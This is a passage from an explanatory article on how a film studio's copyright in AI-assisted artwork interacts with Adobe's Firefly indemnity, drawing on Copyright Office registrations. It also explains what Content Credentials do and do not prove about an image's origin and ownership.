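Suppose a staff artist draws Brask climbing the mast, the sketch-to-image model turns the drawing into a full painting, and the artist repaints the face, the sail and the moonlight. The studio has a much better claim here. It owns the sketch, and its rights cover whatever parts of the sketch remain visible in the painting. They also cover the repainted areas if those are creative enough. The waves the model filled in remain unprotected.

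The Copyright Office registered *Rose Enigma*, which Kris Kashtanova made by feeding a hand-drawn picture into an image generator, but limited the claim to what remained visible of the drawing. In January 2025 it also registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, by Kent Keirsey of Invoke, whose team later joined Foundry. Keirsey generated an image, then repeatedly chose areas of it to replace with newly generated material. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the pieces, but not the pieces themselves.

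The steps that strengthen the studio's copyright weaken Adobe's indemnity. The untouched poster has the weakest copyright but the clearest indemnity, provided the contract covers Foundry. The repainted picture has a stronger copyright, but Adobe has more grounds to reject a claim because the studio started with a non-text input and modified the output. The copyright is probably worth more for a main character, while the studio may prefer the indemnity for a disposable background.

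A few generated shots do not endanger the copyright in a whole film, since people write, direct and edit it. The studio would have to disclose any significant AI-generated material when it registered the film. Others might be free to reuse a generated shot, such as one of an empty sea. Keeping the sketch, the raw output and the layered Photoshop file would help the studio show which parts a person made.

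### What Content Credentials prove

Content Credentials are a record attached to a file, showing how someone made it and whether they used AI. The software that creates the record also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs the record and hash with a digital key. Anyone can then check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Adobe adds Content Credentials when a user downloads or exports work that includes a Firefly asset.

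A valid credential on the Brask poster is good evidence that it came from Adobe's software and that the file is intact. It does not prove that Adobe licensed all of its training data, that the lighthouse doesn't infringe anyone's copyright, or that the studio owns the picture. The signature protects the record from later changes but does not guarantee that the record was complete to begin with. The credential also doesn't show whether an artist's edits were creative enough for copyright, so the layered file is still useful.

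A missing credential proves even less, because a picture without one could still be AI-generated. Taking a screenshot usually removes the credential, as do many websites and file conversions.

Adobe's Creative Cloud terms forbid users from removing or altering Content Credentials. This could cause trouble in film work, where a shot may pass through several programs and file formats before it reaches the screen. A studio should ask whether losing the credentials in an ordinary file conversion breaks that rule, because Adobe does not indemnify outputs used in violation of its terms.
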